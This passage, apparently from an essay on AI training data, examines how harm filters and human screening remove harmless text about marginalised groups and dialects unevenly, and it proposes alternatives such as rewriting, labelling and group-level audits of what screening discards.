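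The losses were also concentrated in certain occupations. "Pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, though it was not among the five most common before filtering. Losing these mentions might make the remaining text about women less sexualized. The benchmark covers only people with an entry in Wikidata, a public database, so it doesn't measure how filtering affects text about an unnamed nurse or refugee.

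### How removal can bias the whole dataset

Screening can make a dataset more biased as a whole even when it leaves the individual items less biased. Suppose workers write 1,000 character descriptions, 100 of them about disabled people. Of these, 20 are demeaning, 30 are harmless accounts of prejudice, such as a blind innkeeper's complaint that guests treat him as a child, and 50 are neither. Annotators flag 18 of the demeaning descriptions, but also 24 of the accounts of prejudice because those repeat insulting remarks. They flag 10 of the 900 other descriptions.

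| | Before screening | After screening |
|---|---|---|
| All descriptions | 1,000 | 948 |
| Descriptions of disabled people | 100 (10%) | 58 (6%) |
| Demeaning, as a share of those | 20% | 3% |
| Accounts of prejudice, as a share of those | 30% | 10% |

This screen left only two demeaning descriptions of disabled people, which is a success by the usual measure. But it also made disabled characters much rarer, and those that remain now hardly ever talk about how others treat them.

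Filtering with the Shutterstock list had a similar effect on C4, a large collection of web text. Deas and colleagues compared versions of C4 with and without this step. The list reduced the whole collection from 395 million documents to 365 million, a loss of about 8%, but documents that a classifier identified as African American English fell from 447,032 to 280,604, a loss of 37%.

The list did remove many stereotyped texts, as its users intended. Annotators still judged that about a quarter of the remaining texts they reviewed for stereotypes reinforced them. The annotators were native speakers of the dialect, but they agreed no better than chance about which texts reinforced stereotypes (kappa = −0.02). The document counts are also rough, because the annotators found no features of the dialect in more than half of the texts they checked. Many of those texts were lists of search terms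 or rappers' names.

### The case for strict removal

Developers have reasons to accept losing some harmless text. A harmless web page is usually easy to replace because web text is plentiful, but a model that repeats abuse can hurt people and embarrass its developer. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) add in *Safety Pretraining* that once a model has learned unsafe patterns, later training tends to hide them rather than remove them. They rated each text with two classifiers and used the more severe rating to miss as little unsafe text as possible, which is much like discarding an item after a single flag.

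Developers still remove unwanted content from training data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated filters that removed sexual or otherwise unsuitable content from the pretraining data and deleted sensitive personal details. The model's developers plan to add filters for specific harms.

The case for filtering is weaker for stereotypes than for dangerous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering out text related to biological threats gave models lasting protection, but that similar filtering has worked less well against toxicity. One explanation is that a model can't easily reconstruct technical facts it has never seen, but may need some exposure to toxic behaviour to learn to avoid it. Stereotypes seem closer to toxicity, since a model can pick them up from many ordinary sentences. Filtering can also make models worse at recognizing toxic text, according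 to earlier research cited in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*.

### Revising, labelling and adding context

Maini and colleagues used a language model to rewrite much of the text they considered harmful, with an explanation, instead of discarding it all. In one example, a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent explains lynching to a child. A model trained on such text can still learn that lynchings happened and why they were wrong. But the researchers print only the opening of the conversation, which mentions neither Duluth nor 1920, so rewriting can also lose information.

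They also tried labelling, which inserts a tag into harmful passages during training. When the finished model writes, a program steers it away from words likely to lead to the tag. Combining filtering, rewriting, examples of refusals and tags reduced the success rate of attempts to get harmful output from 38.8% to 8.4%. That test covered harmful requests, not stereotypes.

Labelling keeps the text but doesn't correct the annotators' mistakes. If they tag dialect as harmful, the model may learn to avoid it, much as GPT-2 did after detoxification. A more specific label, such as "quotes a stereotype in order to reject it", would be safer than a general warning.

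These alternatives may suit crowdsourced datasets better than web text, because the datasets are smaller and the writers are often still available. A reviewer could change "The blind innkeeper is helpless without his wife" to "The blind innkeeper runs the tavern with his wife". If a line of dialogue looks offensive, the reviewer could read the lines around it or ask the worker what the character meant. The team could also pay for new descriptions of any group that lost too many to filtering. But revision doesn't always help much, as Trhlik and colleagues found with their softened sentences.

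### Whether human screening does the same

Most of this evidence concerns automated filters on web text. Human screening of crowdsourced text could be better or worse. Captions and character descriptions contain little pornography and probably little dialect, and a person can recognize a quotation, which a word list can't. But annotators often spend only seconds on an item, and toxicity classifiers learned many of their mistakes from human labels.

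A team could audit what its screening removes by recording which groups each item mentions before screening and keeping the discarded items. Comparing flag rates between groups would be a start, but it wouldn't show why the rates differ. If annotators flag 12% of the items about Muslims and 3% of those about Christians, the crowdworkers may have written more stereotypes about Muslims.

The more useful figure is the share of harmless items about each group that the screen discards. To estimate it, a second panel that includes members of those groups would read a random mix of discarded and accepted items without knowing which were which. The team would then adjust for how many of each it had sampled. A screen that discarded 8% of the harmless items about Muslims and 2% of those about Christians would be removing harmless text unevenly. The panel should also note which items contain testimony,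 dialect, reclaimed words or quotation, so that the team can change its instructions to correct specific mistakes.

A team should separately test how filtering affects a model. COMeT's statements about nationalities and religions became less accurate after filtering, so the test should cover how well a model trained on the screened data understands and writes about each group, as well as whether it stereotypes them. The random-removal control should lose as much text about each group as the filter removed, so that the team can tell whether a decline comes from losing particular kinds of text, such as accounts of prejudice.
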